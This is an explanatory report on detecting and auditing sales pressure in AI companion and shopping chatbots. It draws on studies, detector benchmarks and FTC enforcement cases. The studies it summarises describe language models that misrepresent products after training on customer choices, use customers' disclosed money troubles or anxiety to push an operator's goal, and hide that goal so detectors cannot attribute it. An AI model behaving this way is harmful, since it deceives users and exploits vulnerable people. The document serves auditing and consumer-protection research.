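In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models write sales pitches for electronics, let simulated customers choose between the pitches, and trained the models on the winners. With one training method, a Llama model's pitches beat those of its untrained version in about 56 per cent of comparisons, and real people preferred them at about the same rate. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent, despite instructions to stay truthful.

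That is a small increase, and the widely quoted "14.0 per cent" is the same change in relative terms. The second model, Qwen, misrepresented products more often after training, with the rate rising from 0.91 per cent to between 1.27 and 1.43 per cent, but its sales barely improved. This complicates the claim that models become less honest as they get better at selling. Training on customers' choices seems able to make a model less honest even when the seller gains almost nothing.

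### Why there may be no instruction to find

In all of this training work, the harmful behaviour appeared without anyone ordering it. An auditor who read an operator's system prompt and every internal message about a character might therefore find no request to sell or to make anyone feel guilty.

Which paired tests work also depends on how the goal got into the system. If the goal is in the prompt, someone with access can delete the line and run the conversation again. Deleting the line won't remove a habit learned in training, so the test should instead compare the model with a version that didn't have that training. Usually only the company has such a version.

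Testers can compare free and paying accounts from outside the company. A difference between the accounts is good evidence of a revenue goal, but the lack of one is weak evidence against it. A model that learned from all users' reactions to produce pleading messages may still send them to subscribers who have nothing left to buy. The tester would then see no difference and might clear the company, even though the pleading began as a way to keep customers.

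When a system pressures users, revenue-linked training is not necessarily the cause. Models also learn neediness from human fiction, and a company that rewards retention may mostly get a companion that remembers names and writes better jokes. To attribute the pressure to revenue-linked training, an auditor needs to know what the company rewarded and whether that reward increased the behaviour.

### Scripted features around the model

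Scripted selling doesn't require the model to be persuasive. When a user sends a set number of messages, reaches a relationship level or taps a locked picture, a rule makes the app display a fixed screen or has the character say a prewritten line. The upgrade pitch that Paradot showed to users who wanted to see their character's memories appears to be scripted in this way. The manipulative farewells in the experiments that De Freitas summarises were also prewritten, and a single sentence was enough to delay people's departure.

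Scripts are the easiest route to attribute to the operator, because somebody had to write the rule and an outside tester can trigger it repeatedly. If 20 new accounts all get the same sentence at the fiftieth message, it was probably scripted rather than generated by the model.

Mixed designs are harder to recognise. When a user has ten free messages left, the software could add an instruction to the prompt, such as "mention the yearly plan in character", and remove it afterwards. The model would word the offer differently each time, and an auditor who asked for the standing prompt would not see the instruction. Meta's characters already combine the two in another way. The model decides when an unrequested picture would enrich the conversation, then calls separate software to make it. Meta did this to increase engagement. In an app that charges for pictures, the same mechanism could create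 sales opportunities at moments the model selects.

### Whether shopping assistants tell us about companions

Much of this evidence comes from shopping assistants and may not apply to companions. People use a shopping assistant to choose a product, so they want recommendations, compare several options, and leave when they have decided. People go to a companion for company, and it mostly sells more of itself. A chatbot that can steer someone from one free novel to another may not be able to get a lonely person to pay $79.99.

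The objection is much weaker against the findings about the models. Companion apps also run on language models, and playing a girlfriend doesn't obviously stop a model from following a commercial instruction in its prompt. Models in these apps can probably also conceal a sales goal, tend to omit a sponsorship and differ widely from one another, though perhaps not to the same degree. The objection doesn't apply to the evidence on training for engagement, because Chai and Meta trained social characters and measured the effect on real users.

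The 61.2 per cent in the e-book experiment probably overstates how easily a chatbot could sell a subscription, because participants had to pick a book and paid nothing for it. On the other hand, the sponsored books were random and the chatbot had no history with the participants. A companion with three months of conversations about someone's evenings could choose much better what to offer and when. But its maker could also lose more if users found out. In the e-book experiment, about 5 in 100 participants gave up their book for the dollar after learning that the chatbot had been told to persuade them, compared with about 1 in 100 in the search group. A user who learns the same thing about a companion might stop using it.

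No experiment described here gave a companion a commercial instruction and then measured what its long-standing users spent. The effect of a "Sponsored" label on a message from a character the user loves is also untested, and so is whether a companion with a sales target would bring up a user's debts or divorce without being told to. The payday-loan trials come closest to an answer, but they used a few lines of text to represent the user instead of a real person.

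## What can be detected from conversations alone

An outside tester can examine only a companion app's screens and conversations, not its system prompt or training records. Researchers have made much more progress with the screens than with the conversations.

### Audits of screens and buttons

*Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019), an early large audit now mainly of historical interest, covered about 11,000 shopping websites. The researchers used a crawler, a program that opens web pages automatically, to put products in the basket, go to the checkout and save the text it found. Software grouped similar pieces of text, so the researchers could look through about 10,000 groups instead of 13 million fragments. They found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites, or 11.1 per cent of the sites. In 169 cases, the site tried to shame customers out of declining something, the shopping-site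 tactic most similar to a companion's hurt reply.

The crawler revisited some sites every four hours for five days to catch false claims. A countdown that keeps restarting shows that the deadline is fake. The researchers found 234 deceptive patterns this way, on 183 sites. The true totals were probably higher, because the crawler ignored colour and layout and looked at only a few pages per site. The same method would work on the fixed parts of a companion app, such as a "today only" discount on the yearly plan that comes back every day.

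A language model can now do much of the clicking and reading in an audit. In *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026) had GPT-5 operate a browser on the websites of 456 data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. It looked for dark patterns in the steps people must follow to request their own data under California law. On 100 sites that people had already checked, the agent was right about whether a given pattern was present 86.7 per cent of the time. It was right 70.8 per cent of the time when given only definitions of the patterns, and most of the improvement came from adding worked examples. The researchers drew some of those examples from the same 100 sites, so the agent may do worse on unfamiliar ones.

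That accuracy also covers only the visits the agent completed, which were 87 per cent for those 100 sites and 79 per cent for the rest. Browser crashes and tests designed to block bots stopped many of the others. The agent did best on patterns visible on a single screen, such as needless extra steps. It noticed hidden information only 40.5 per cent of the time, and it also struggled when instructions were scattered over several pages. It would probably also have difficulty detecting an upgrade offer that appears only after fifty messages.

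### Why steering in prose is harder to find

A language model can word an offer differently each time and make it only to certain users, whereas a "subscribe" button looks the same to every visitor. Users themselves are poor at detecting bias. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, few people noticed any when the chatbot hid its sales goal.

Software that looks for advertisements in chatbot replies needs examples to learn from. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (2026) found no public collection of real ones, so researchers have had to make their own. One dataset contains 11,303 replies from two commercial chatbots, and researchers used GPT-4 to insert advertisements into 6,401 of them. A detector trained on that dataset learns to recognize advertisements that GPT-4 wrote on request, but a companion that has talked to the same person for months might sell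 quite differently.

In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) introduced the first benchmark for dark patterns in language models' replies. They sent 14 models 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of dark pattern, and used three of the same models to judge the replies. On average, 48 per cent of replies contained the dark pattern that the prompt was meant to provoke, and the rates for individual models ranged from 30 to 61 per cent. All 14 models are now old, so the rates reveal little about current products.

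The benchmark also fits companions badly. Its "user retention" category, which applied to 77 per cent of replies to the relevant prompts, measures whether a chatbot tries to create a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what it is. Nearly every companion would fail that test whether or not it had anything to sell. Another category, brand bias, is closer to a commercial motive. Kran and colleagues conclude that some models are "explicitly designed to favor their developers' products", but a model could also pick up such a preference from its training text without anyone intending it. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't systematically test the private system prompts of finished products, where an operator would most easily put a sales goal.

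### Measuring what the operator's goal adds

To attribute a push to the operator, an auditor has to know what the model would have said without the operator's goal. Goal-Anchored Probing, a method from *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), measures this first.

In one example, a customer who is very short of money has to choose between a $420 refund from an airline and a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund in all 20 attempts when its instructions contained no sales goal. When the system prompt told it to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher, worth $270 less, and used the customer's lack of money as a reason to take it ("considering how tight things are right now").

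The method has five steps:

1. Ask the model to choose between two options 20 times, with no operator goal. Keep the question only if at least 12 answers are clear and at least 80 per cent of those pick the same option.
2. Make the other option the operator's goal. The model wouldn't normally recommend it, so a rise in recommendations for it should come from the instruction.
3. Write each customer message in two versions that differ by one sentence. "Money is extremely tight for me right now" becomes "Money is not an issue for me right now". Other pairs concern anxiety, lack of knowledge and having nobody to talk to.
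4. Run both versions with no goal, an openly stated goal, a goal the model must hide, a goal described as approved company policy, and a goal worth 100 points to the model.
5. Label each reply for whether it pushes the goal and whether it uses the customer's disclosure to do so. Sympathy alone doesn't count as exploitation, and neither does explaining the costs.

The researchers applied this to 15 models and 540 invented situations in areas such as travel, health and insurance, and collected 619,600 replies. Two other language models labelled the replies, and two people labelled 300 of them without knowing which instruction the tested model had received. Where the two people agreed, the labelling models' shared label for exploitation matched theirs 96 per cent of the time.

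The main measure is a difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups change:

τ = (V₁ − V₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

V is the percentage of replies that exploit the customer's disclosure when the customer reveals a vulnerability, and C is the percentage that use the customer's statement in the same way when the customer says the opposite. The subscript is 1 when the model has a goal and 0 when it doesn't.

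Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model exploits a customer's lack of money in 4 per cent of replies without a goal and 25 per cent with one. When customers say money is not an issue, it uses that statement as a selling point in 3 per cent of replies without a goal and 12 per cent with one. The difference between the two increases is (25 − 4) − (12 − 3) = 12 percentage points. Measuring only the poorer customers would have given 21 points, but 9 of those reflect a general habit of turning whatever the customer says into a reason to buy, such as telling a well-off customer that they can easily afford the more expensive option.

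### Which models exploited a disclosure

Fourteen of the 15 models followed the operator's goal. Across the nine open models, which anyone can download and run, 13.9 per cent of replies pushed the goal when there was no instruction, and 54.1 per cent did when an instruction stated the goal openly. The promise of points raised the share to 69.3 per cent. The Gemini models pushed an openly stated goal in at least 86 per cent of replies.

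Twelve of the 15 models exploited distress or financial strain. In the open models, an open goal raised exploitation by 10.4 points more for customers short of money than for well-off ones, and by 6.7 points more for anxious customers than for calm ones. When the goal was to sell the more expensive or faster option, the effect of anxiety rose to 14.5 points. This is worrying for companions because their operators might want to upsell to upset users.

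Overall, the models did not target customers for disclosing that they had nobody to talk to. But when the models did use that disclosure, they most often offered to be the one the customer could rely on. GPT-4.1-mini, told to sell a computer-support plan for $30 a month, compared it to having "a friendly tech expert available just for you". A companion routinely makes that kind of offer, so it would be much harder to tell when it was selling.

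GPT-6.1-sol was the exception, pushing the goal in no more than 2.1 per cent of replies, whatever the instruction. GPT-5.4-mini followed an open goal in 31.3 per cent of replies, but the goal made it exploit customers with money worries less than customers without them. Model developers can therefore prevent much of this behaviour, and an operator's choice of model may matter as much as its prompt. However, every goal in the experiment went against the model's own recommendation, so GPT-6.1-sol might still sell hard when it would have recommended the product anyway.

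The situations were also artificial. Each customer had two options to choose between, sent one message in English and got one reply. The experiment measured what the models wrote, not whether anyone would have followed the advice.

### How well software spots an exploitative push

An outside tester can't use Goal-Anchored Probing on a finished app, because it requires changing the system prompt, but can use a detector trained on replies collected with that method. Jiang and colleagues trained small language models as detectors on the open models' replies to openly stated goals, then tested the detectors on new situations, other kinds of instruction and six proprietary models.

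The hardest task was separating exploitative pushes from ordinary sales talk. Half of the test replies were exploitative, so guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time. The best detector was 79 per cent accurate when given only the reply and 83 per cent accurate when also given the customer's message. AI judges with no special training averaged at most 62 per cent, so an auditor can't just ask a chatbot whether a conversation is manipulative.

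The customer's message matters because the same reply can be exploitative to one person and harmless to another. "This will take the worry off your hands" exploits a weakness only if the customer has admitted to worrying. To test this, the researchers replaced the sentence in which the customer disclosed a weakness with its opposite, and collected 4,226 replies whose label changed as a result. A detector given only those replies did no better than chance, while one also given the customers' messages was right 96.1 per cent of the time.

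The detectors made most of their mistakes with customers who were short of money, for whom those mistakes matter most. The best proprietary model missed 30.4 per cent of exploitative pushes aimed at these customers, but only 3.3 per cent of those aimed at customers who said money was no problem. Kind and exploitative replies often mention the same trouble in similar words, which may explain the difference.

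False alarms become a bigger problem when exploitation is rare. In a more natural mixture of open-model replies, 9.1 per cent were exploitative pushes. Out of 1,000 such replies, the better detector would catch about 61 of the 91 exploitative ones and wrongly flag about 32 others. If only 1 per cent of a companion's replies were exploitative and the detector's error rates stayed the same, about five in six of its flags would be wrong. Someone would therefore have to read every flagged reply before anyone accused the operator.

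Performance also fell when a customer disclosed a kind of vulnerability that was missing from the training data. AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen exploitative push than to a randomly chosen ordinary one, dropped from 84 per cent to 73 per cent. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Companion users disclose many things that the four training sentences don't cover, such as a bereavement or their attachment to the character itself.

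### When the operator hides the goal

Finding an exploitative push doesn't show who is responsible for it, because models also push options without being told to. The researchers therefore trained other detectors to tell whether a push came from an operator's goal. These detectors reached an AUROC of about 94 per cent when the goal was openly stated. When the system prompt told the model to hide its goal and write like a neutral adviser, AUROC fell to 61 per cent for the open models and 53 per cent for the proprietary ones, barely better than guessing.

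This is because the detectors had learned to recognise the sales language that an open goal produces. A model that hides its goal leaves out most of that language, and what remains looks like a recommendation the model might have made anyway. Two human annotators did little better, correctly attributing 56 and 66 per cent of 50 such pushes.

Detectors could still distinguish exploitative persuasion from ordinary persuasion when the goal was hidden, with an AUROC of 89 to 90 per cent. An auditor might therefore be fairly confident that a companion had used someone's debts to sell a subscription, without knowing whether anyone had instructed it to do so.

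Training the attribution detectors on a mixture of all four kinds of goal raised AUROC for hidden goals in the proprietary models from 53 to 84 per cent. Most of the gain came from including hidden goals in the training data, so an operator that invented a new way to hide its goal would be harder to detect until auditors collected examples of it.

A detector trained only on open goals still reached 88 per cent when the model hid its goal by writing like "a caring friend", but this result may not carry over to companions. The pushes without a goal came from ordinary customer-service assistants, so a caring friend stood out among them. A companion sounds like a caring friend all the time, so its warmth would not indicate that it had a sales goal.

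Better detectors won't remove the problem entirely. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that outputs alone can't in general identify what caused them, because different hidden mechanisms can produce the same text. It suggests comparing the deployed system with a reference model that lacks the suspected intervention:

Δ(x) = D(P_production(· | x), P_reference(· | x))

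Here x is a prompt, each P is the probability distribution over a system's replies to x, and D measures how much the two distributions differ. If Δ is large for prompts about subscriptions and small for all others, something about subscriptions is changing the replies. But an outside tester rarely has a reference model to compare with.

Testers may at least be able to tell whether two accounts run on different instructions. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports a method that fingerprints unfamiliar system prompts from ordinary conversation, with an AUROC of 77 per cent from one conversation and 94 per cent from 50. An auditor could use a similar method to check whether free and paying users get different prompts. A difference would be a good reason to investigate further, but it wouldn't show what either prompt said, and it could have an innocent explanation,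 such as paying users having access to more features.

### Replaying the same offer

Paired replay avoids some of these problems by keeping the customer and the product the same and changing only the message. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) applied it to a language model acting as an online travel agent that earns commission.

The agent was told to maximise commission and first wrote a message recommending a holiday package to a simulated traveller. A plain template then presented the same package to the same traveller, listing only its name, price, commission rate and extras. A second language model read each message and rated how well the package seemed to fit, how much it trusted the message, and how risky and how urgent the purchase seemed. A fixed formula added a small adjustment for these ratings to the package's value minus its price, and the offer counted as accepted if the total was high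 enough.

In 12 of 143 pairs, the simulated traveller accepted only after the sales message, and in one pair only after the plain template. In the other 130, the decision was the same after both. The steering effect was (12 − 1) / 143, or 7.69 percentage points, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.003). With another model playing the traveller, the effect was 3.5 points, but only five decisions changed, too few for a statistically reliable result. A larger sample of 270 pairs gave a reliable effect of about 3 points.

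Liu suggests that a compliance report could quote the result as "7.7 extra commission-steered recommendations per 100 paired traveler sessions". That wording is misleading because both versions recommended the same package, and the difference was in whether a simulated traveller accepted it. Liu also selected travellers who were already close to accepting or refusing, so the effect across all travellers would probably be smaller. Liu does say that the experiment is not direct evidence about real customers.

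The plain template isn't an ideal comparison either, because it was shorter and drier than the sales message and stated the commission rate, which might put a buyer off. Some of the 7.69 points could come from friendly writing rather than from the commission. A stronger test would compare the sales message with one from the same model when instructed to serve the traveller. For companions, testers would also need to replay the weeks of conversation before the offer, since much of the influence may come from them.

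### Steering by what the system asks

A system can also steer people without making an unfair recommendation, by asking only about the features on which a sponsored product does well. An honest user's answers will then supply the reasons to choose that product. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) illustrates this with two invented pairs of headphones. Pair B is more comfortable, pair A is much better on another feature, and both have the same battery life.

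The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more, the user says comfort, and the assistant recommends B. A user who cares most about the feature on which A wins would give the same answer, because the question never mentioned that feature. On Li's scale of how well a product suits the user, A would score 0.76 for this person and B 0.52. Someone who cares most about comfort would have an identical conversation, and B would be the better choice for them. Nobody could tell from the transcript which of the two users got bad advice.

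Li tested the idea on 40 simulated shopping cases. A language model asked one question, and the same model then made the recommendation in a separate session, without being told which product was sponsored. With neutral questions, the recommender chose the sponsored product in 40 per cent of cases. This rose to 70 per cent when the questioner was told to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out its rival's. The change left 12 of the 40 simulated users worse off and none better off.

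An AI judge then read 20 of the conversations with slanted questions. It found every recommendation consistent with what the user had said, although five users had ended up with a clearly worse product. When it assessed the question instead of the recommendation, it noted in all 20 conversations that the assistant had not asked about the real trade-off. An auditor could therefore catch this kind of steering by reading whole conversations and noting what the system never asks.

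Evidence that this happens in practice is lacking. A milder instruction, which told the questioner that the platform benefited from one product but that it should remain helpful, changed no recommendations. The cases also all used the same simple trade-off between two products. But a companion has many more chances to ask questions. It could regularly ask whether a user would feel closer to it with voice calls or with pictures, both of which cost extra, and never ask whether they can afford either.

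### Tools that warn the user

Most of these methods help an auditor after the conversation has ended. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that warns users while they are still chatting. A separate language model checks each reply for five kinds of dark pattern, and a cartoon dog beside the chat barks when the model finds one.

The researchers assigned 150 people to five groups of 30. Everyone planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot that followed a script containing ten dark patterns. In one, the chatbot praised a hotel that had worse reviews and a higher price than its neighbour. People without the tool followed the chatbot's slanted suggestions 71.7 per cent of the time, while those who saw warnings they could dismiss followed them 53.7 per cent of the time. Half of the people without the tool chose the worse hotel, compared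 with 13 per cent of those who saw the warnings.

Neither making people write a reply to each warning nor teaching them about dark patterns beforehand clearly helped. The warnings also didn't make people better at pointing out manipulation. Participants could flag any message that looked suspicious, but 80 per cent flagged none of the scripted dark patterns. An operator therefore can't cite a lack of user complaints as evidence that its companion doesn't manipulate people.

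The tool agreed with the script on about 80 per cent of the chatbot's messages. In the group that benefited, roughly one alert in three came where the script had no dark pattern. The experiment had no group that saw alerts at random, so the alerts may have worked partly by making people more cautious in general. General caution would still be useful to someone choosing a hotel, but it could be unpleasant for someone talking to a companion, who might start to doubt messages that had nothing wrong with them.

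In tests with flights, Maier and colleagues found that asking for a neutral comparison table reduced sponsored recommendations to zero in the two OpenAI models they tried. Companion users instead need a tool that can judge emotional talk.

SHIELD monitors companion chats for unhealthy emotional behaviour in general. According to *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025), it reduced the rate of inappropriate emotional replies from 10–16 per cent to 3–8 per cent across five chatbot models. Poonsiriwong and colleagues point out that its developers tested it on artificial, single-turn conversations and not with users. Of its interventions, 63.3 per cent were correct, and the other messages it flagged were acceptable. SHIELD would also treat a jealous message the same way whether or not the operator profited from it.

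## What only the company's records can show

A companion's operator can usually find out from its records which instructions produced a message, who saw it and who paid afterwards. These records can show what an outside tester has to guess, such as whether a sales goal led the companion to send a jealous message. But each type of record proves only part of the case, and few people outside the company can see any of them.

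### Prompts, training rewards and staff targets

A system prompt that tells the character to mention the yearly plan shows that the operator wanted the character to promote it. Past versions of the prompt are even more useful. An auditor can use them to date the instruction, read any reason an employee gave for adding it, and replay old conversations with and without it. The auditor should also ask for the full text the model received before particular replies, because software can add a sales instruction for a few messages and then remove it.

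Past versions of a company's public promises matter too. In October 2026, the US Justice Department's bankruptcy office said that Character.ai should document earlier versions of its privacy policy and how it had told users about changes. The company had updated the policy on 1 July while trying to sell its assets (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*).

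Training records show what the company rewarded the model for. A reward for user spending would connect the model's behaviour directly to revenue. If the company rewarded longer conversations instead, the auditor also needs evidence that the company expected longer conversations to bring in money, such as an internal analysis of how chat time predicts subscriptions. With saved copies of the model from before and after the training, the auditor can send both the same goodbye message and compare their replies.

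Staff targets are evidence of motive. If the people who design a character earn a bonus when more users upgrade, they have a reason to make it persuasive even if nobody writes a sales instruction. Under the duty of loyalty that Lange proposes, such a target might come close to proving a breach. Proving harm still requires evidence of what users did.

Revenue logs matched to conversations show what the character said before each purchase. They might show that many people buy after a sad message, but they can't show whether the message caused the purchase, so they are most useful for deciding what to test.

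### What a randomised test proves

In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a message or screen to randomly chosen groups of users. Since only chance decides who sees which version, a large enough difference in sales must come from the versions. The company can also keep a holdout group for months, long enough to see who renews. But a holdout won't reveal the effect of habits the model learned in training unless those users get a version of the model without that training.

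The test records also show what the company knew. If managers learned that a guilt-inducing message led to more sales and more refunds than a plain one, and chose it anyway, they could hardly blame the result on the model's tendencies. If they never looked at refunds, the records would show that they chose messages by sales alone.

### Why higher sales don't prove harm

Suppose a random half of free users hear about the yearly plan from their character, and they buy it more often than the other half. The sales figures would be the same whether the extra buyers hadn't known that the plan removed the message limit and were delighted with it, or paid because they couldn't bear to make the character sad.

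Nobody can identify the extra buyers individually, because some people who heard the offer would have bought the plan anyway. But an auditor can estimate what share of the extra purchases ended in a refund:

(R₁ − R₀) / (S₁ − S₀)

S is the number of purchases per 100 users and R is the number of refunds per 100 users. The subscript is 1 for the group that heard the offer from the character and 0 for the other group. If the offer led to 100 extra sales and 60 extra refunds, about 60 per cent of the extra sales were refunded. This estimate assumes that the offer put nobody off buying and didn't affect refunds among people who would have bought anyway. The estimate is more informative than the refund rate for all buyers, which could look low because most of them needed no persuading.

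Refund records leave out people who are too embarrassed to ask for a refund or don't know they can. Early cancellations include some of these people, but careful buyers often turn off automatic renewal on the first day even when they are happy with the plan. The auditor should therefore compare cancellations between the two groups, as with refunds.

A regret survey asks buyers some weeks after a purchase whether they would make it again. It should ask about the purchase and not just the character, because a user may adore the character and still wish they hadn't paid. People who left in anger are less likely to answer, so the survey may underestimate regret.

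An auditor can also check whether the offer increases sales more among users who had told the character about a bereavement, debts or other distress. Only disclosures from before the test should count, since the offer itself may prompt people to disclose more. A bigger increase among distressed users would be a warning sign, but it wouldn't prove exploitation, because lonely people may benefit most from extra conversation. If those users also asked for more refunds and expressed more regret, that explanation would be much less convincing.

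Complaints help show what the company knew, but they are a poor guide to how often manipulation happens, since many users don't notice it.

### The Credit Karma case

The best model for using A/B results as evidence is the FTC's case against Credit Karma, which lets people check their credit scores and markets other companies' credit cards to them. Credit Karma targeted its offers using the more than 2,500 data points it held on each person, including income. According to the FTC (2022), the company falsely told many people between February 2018 and April 2021 that they were "pre-approved" for credit.

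Credit Karma tested telling users they were "pre-approved" against telling them their chance of approval was "excellent". The law firm Venable (2022) notes that more people clicked on "pre-approved". Credit Karma promoted that claim heavily, with large type and colourful graphics.

The lenders still had to assess every application, and for many offers they rejected almost a third of the "pre-approved" people who applied. Each application led to a formal credit check, which often lowered the person's credit score. Credit Karma added disclaimers, but the FTC points out in its guidance for businesses that some of them were reassuring, such as "approval isn't guaranteed, but 90% of pre-approved applicants get this card".

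The FTC alleged that Credit Karma knew from its test that "pre-approved" gave people a false sense of certainty. The test alone is weak evidence, because a true claim can also attract more clicks. Other records made the case much stronger. The lenders' decisions showed that the claim was often wrong, and the company's customer service training material listed a common question from people whose "pre-approved" application had failed: "How is that possible?!?!?!" The FTC also relied on complaints the company had received, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2022).

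Credit Karma said it "fundamentally disagrees" with the allegations (The Well News, *FTC Accuses Credit Karma of Making False Claims*). It settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The commissioners finalized the order in January 2023 by a 4–0 vote, according to the Southern Maryland Chronicle (2023).

The order required Credit Karma to pay $3 million for people who had wasted time on applications, and to stop misleading people about whether they were approved or likely to be. The company also had to preserve its research on customers, including A/B tests, surveys, click records and session recordings. Each violation of a final order could cost up to $46,517.

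An auditor of a companion app could combine records in the same way, but would find it harder to prove harm. A lender's rejection showed that a "pre-approved" applicant hadn't been approved, but no such document would show that a user was wrong to buy the yearly plan after the character said it would be lonely. The auditor would have to rely on refunds, cancellations and regret surveys instead.

### Who can obtain the records

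Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency order companies to answer questions for a study, even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025, the FTC sent such orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies (which runs Character.ai), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) covers many of the records an auditor would want:

- every way the company earns or plans to earn money from its companions, and any connection it has made between that income and how much people use them
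- monthly revenue from each source, broken down by age group
- plans and features meant to make chats longer or more frequent, including presentations to investors
- system prompts for the 25 most popular characters in each age group, with the date of and reason for each important change
- research, including A/B tests, on whether the product harms users or affects how long they chat
- protective measures the company considered, and why it rejected any of them
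- complaints from users and concerns raised by staff

The companies also have to describe how they disclose that someone has paid for a recommendation. An official at each company must swear to its answers.

The FTC asked for total and new subscribers each month, but did not ask directly about refunds or cancellations. It can use those totals to work out roughly how many people left, but not whether they left because they regretted accepting an offer the character had made. The seven companies don't include Luka, which makes Replika, or the makers of the other four apps that Rauh and colleagues examined.

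The study was still under way on 15 April 2026, according to the FTC's *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) to a Senate committee. The testimony discussed the study in relation to children and teenagers but didn't mention revenue, so the final report may contain little about selling. Companies' answers often take years to become a public report, according to DLA Piper. The agency's October 2026 subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic are separate and concern safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

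Users who sue an operator can demand relevant records through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over documents. This suits individual cases, because a user's lawyers can ask for the exact conversations and instructions that came before a purchase. But courts often keep sensitive documents confidential, and a settlement can end the case before a public trial. In 2026, Character.ai settled several lawsuits that accused it of pushing teenagers to self-harm and suicide (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

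In the European Union, national consumer authorities can demand documents and data relevant to a suspected breach of consumer law. The Digital Services Act also lets approved researchers get data from very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Character.ai had only 12 million worldwide, according to the Justice Department filing that Smalley describes. The rule is more likely to help researchers get data about characters on Instagram, though it is unclear how far it covers private conversations with them.

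An operator could also give assessors access to its records voluntarily. No companion company appears to have given outside researchers its prompts, test results and sales records. Chai and Meta have published results from randomised tests on real users, but they chose what to report, and those results measured use rather than spending. A company can withdraw access it gave voluntarily, so the two sides should agree beforehand on what the assessors may see and publish.

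### Trade secrets

The risk that competitors could copy an operator's prompts and training methods is a good reason to limit who sees the records, but not to keep them from everyone. The FTC, for example, promises to report confidential commercial information only in aggregated or anonymous form. It also promises to give a company ten days' notice before most other disclosures of answers the company has marked confidential.

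This protection makes the results less useful to the public. If a report doesn't name the companies that reward their models for longer chats, a Character.ai user can't tell whether Character.ai is one of them. An independent auditor could publish more without revealing a prompt, such as the fact that the operator told the character to sell and how much that instruction increased sales.

### Private conversations

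The privacy objection is stronger, because people tell companions things they wouldn't tell anyone else. When users asked Character.ai's chatbot whether their conversations were private, it replied that it was "a safe, confidential space", according to the Justice Department filing. But the company's privacy policy allowed it to transfer personal information if it sold the business. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley that detailed chats can identify people even after a company removes their names.

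Character.ai plans to transfer users' accounts and chat histories to a new owner. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the platform, at more than $32 million. The deal excludes data from the accounts of users under 18. Character.ai says this is not a sale to a data buyer, because the new owner will keep the service running.

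Before the auction, 42 attorneys general had moved to block the sale over privacy concerns. They said the data included chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts. North Carolina's attorney general said the court had ordered an independent ombudsman to review any sale of user data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December.

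If an operator can hand over chats so that a buyer can run the service, it can hardly argue that privacy rules out every audit. Most audits don't require transcripts to leave the company. The auditor could run the analysis on the company's computers and take away only totals, such as how many distressed users bought the plan and how many asked for a refund. Software would first have to label which users had disclosed distress, and people would need to check a sample of its labels, which they could do using chats from users who had agreed to share them.

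Audits can also conflict with deletion, because a user may want the company to erase a conversation that an auditor would later need as evidence. The company could let the user delete the conversation but keep a record of its own instructions and tests, along with purchase totals for each test group.

### Companies that stop testing

Credit Karma's A/B test became evidence against the company. Other companies may conclude that it is safer not to run such tests, or at least not to measure regret. The Credit Karma order requires the company to keep records of any tests it runs, but doesn't require it to run them. The FTC's question about rejected safeguards has a similar weakness, because a company that never considered a safeguard has nothing to report.

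An operator that relies on tests to improve its characters, as Meta does, would lose a lot by giving them all up. A small operator might get by without formal tests by copying whatever seems to work for its competitors. The greater danger is that companies will keep measuring sales but stop measuring anything that could reveal harm.

Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring companies to keep a holdout whenever a character makes sales offers, and to track refunds and cancellations as well as purchases. Otherwise, a lack of evidence of harm may only mean that the company chose not to look for it. The company would lose some sales to the holdout if the offers work, and a very small app might have too few buyers for a clear result.

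## What United States enforcement has reached

Since 2014, the FTC has acted against several companies that used fake admirers to sell subscriptions. It has also collected large sums from companies that hid a price or made cancelling difficult. But no American case seems to have depended on whether something a generative AI companion said led a user to buy.

Most of these cases ended in settlements, so courts have tested few of the claims. A complaint contains only the government's allegations, and a company that settles usually pays without admitting them.

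### The legal tests

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans two kinds of conduct:

- Deception means misstating or leaving out a fact that matters to the customer's decision, in a way likely to mislead a reasonable person.
- A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and its benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh that injury.

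The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) covers online offers that keep charging customers until they cancel. The seller must disclose the terms clearly before taking payment details, get the customer's express informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

None of these tests requires proof that the persuasion would be weaker if it earned the operator nothing. If a character falsely says that the yearly plan will restore deleted memories, the claim is deceptive whether it came from a sales instruction or from the model's default behavior.

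ROSCA violations are often easier to prove than deception, as in the FTC's case against the bill-payment company Doxo. Doxo told subscribers they could pay all their bills without delivery fees, a claim the court called "unequivocal and false". It put the limits on that offer behind two hyperlinks and did not display the subscription price prominently. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), the court ruled that customers could not have given informed consent to terms Doxo hadn't made clear. The court didn't decide whether Doxo's advertising was deceptive under section 5, because the two sides still disputed the overall impression the ads gave.

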